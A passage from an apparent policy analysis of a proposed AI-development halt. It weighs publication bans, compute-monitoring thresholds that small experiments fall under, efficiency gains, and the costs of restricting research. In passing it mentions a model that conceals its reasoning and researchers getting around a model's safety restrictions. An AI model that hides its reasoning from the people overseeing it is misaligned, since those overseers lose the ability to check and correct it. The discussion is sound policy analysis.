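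If BIS added the efficiency test to the control list but left the rest of the EAR unchanged, the company could escape the licence requirement by posting its secret recipe online, and the university group would never need a licence because it intended to publish. The new entry would therefore stop restricting a method once everyone could get it.

BIS could narrow the exclusion for published information, as it has for some encryption software and firearm files. But narrowing it to control papers would be a prior restraint on speech, and a treaty would not remove that constitutional problem.

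Article VIII does the opposite and forbids publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This would probably slow the spread of new methods, but it would affect universities, which publish most of their work, more than companies that already keep their best methods secret.

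It would also make research harder to monitor. Anyone can read a published paper, and Scher expects that some people who defied a ban would reveal themselves by publishing. If publication stops, officials have to learn about new methods from inspections, informants or the researchers themselves. He proposes that authors submit monitored research for review before publication. This would resemble the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, but it would be mandatory.

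### Experiments too small to see

A government that tried to avoid these problems by monitoring computers instead of defining research could miss many algorithmic innovations. About half of those that Peter Barnett, one of Scher's colleagues, studied in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, or fewer than about 10^21 operations in total.

Under the draft agreement, that half would generally escape monitoring, because the limits are 16 H100s for a cluster and 10^22 operations for a training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, eight H100s can perform 10^21 operations in about a day and a half. The chips would have cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, which is too much for most students but affordable for many companies and university departments. Lowering the cluster limit to seven chips would not help much, since Scher knows of no method that could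 reliably find every group of eight.

Inspectors would still find some violations on larger computers. People in the industry report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers often need a bigger run to find out which are useful. Scher suggests that inspectors could review the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. If they found the university group's optimiser there, they would know that someone had continued the research.

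But this would happen after the discovery, and only if someone used the method on a monitored cluster. The group still needs to know whether it may run its first experiment on eight chips, and its university needs to know whether to allow it. Neither can determine this from computer monitoring without a definition of the research.

### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a halt requires it because better algorithms would gradually make limits on computing power ineffective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years. Developers could then train it without approval, even though it was originally at the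 size above which the agreement would have prohibited training.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another such invention could leave governments little time to lower their limits. A new approach that did not depend on large numbers of AI chips would be worse, because most of the agreement's monitoring tracks chips.

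There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Reason reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the acceleration continues, a government that waits for clearer signs of danger will have less time to act on them.

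A ban might be effective even if some people broke it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce this research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The figure also depends on people still doing most of the research. Once AI systems can do it, someone with enough unmonitored chips will not need many skilled colleagues.

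### The case for keeping research open

The most obvious drawback is the loss of useful technology. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in response to the Sanders-Casar bill that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF (2026)). Exempting medical research would preserve only some of these benefits, because a hospital may gain from a better general-purpose model as well as from one built to read X-rays.

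Restrictions could also hold back safety research. In the interpretability project, a finding about concealed reasoning can make training cheaper too. A strict definition would keep that finding from outside researchers who could check it or use it to make other models safer. This is a particular problem for a halt whose supporters want safety research to catch up.

Some critics accept part of the argument for a halt. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, and wants a federal AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues also doubt that one country could do much. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

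Enforcement would be intrusive. The draft agreement allows officials to interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. Scher's list of possible measures includes lie detectors and sting operations, and he warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A vague definition would make such misuse easier, because almost anyone working on AI could come under suspicion.

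The strength of each case depends partly on what would happen without a ban. If better algorithms are likely to produce an uncontrollable AI within a few years, the ban is worth the loss of medical research. If laboratories can keep advanced AI under control, or if a shortage of chips would slow progress anyway, the restrictions would do more harm than good. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of computing power holds back frontier research.

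### How AI differs from security research

In both security and AI research, the same knowledge can be useful or dangerous. Revising the intrusion-software controls worked for bug reports because a researcher can usually report a flaw to the company that makes the software, which can then fix it. If a university group discovers a cheaper way to train models, such as a new optimiser, there is no flaw to fix and no manufacturer responsible for making the discovery harmless.

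An exclusion for reports to a responsible person would therefore cover less of AI research. It suits a researcher who finds a way around a model's safety restrictions, because the developer can try to block it, and the interpretability team when it tells a developer that the developer's model conceals its reasoning. It does not suit most work on training methods, because the only people to tell are officials or other developers who would like to use the method.

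The danger from a better training method also lasts longer than the danger from an exploit, which becomes much less useful once most people have installed the fix. The training method keeps working, and other researchers can combine it with later improvements. A 90-day delay can give a software company time to protect its customers, but delaying publication of the optimiser by 90 days would only postpone its use unless someone had a plan for that time.

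Intent also matters less for machine-learning research than for software exploits, at least to supporters of a halt. Intent separates a penetration tester from a secret police force with the same exploit, but Scher and colleagues fear that even a well-meaning company could build a superintelligence it cannot control. Checking the buyer's identity would not deal with that risk, although it would help a government mainly concerned with keeping a method from a hostile army.

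AI is easier to control than exploits in one respect, because training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips, while an attacker can often run an exploit on an ordinary laptop. A government that failed to stop someone from inventing a new method might still stop them from using it at full scale. Each improvement in efficiency makes that harder, so the optimiser matters to a halt even if its inventors never train a large model.
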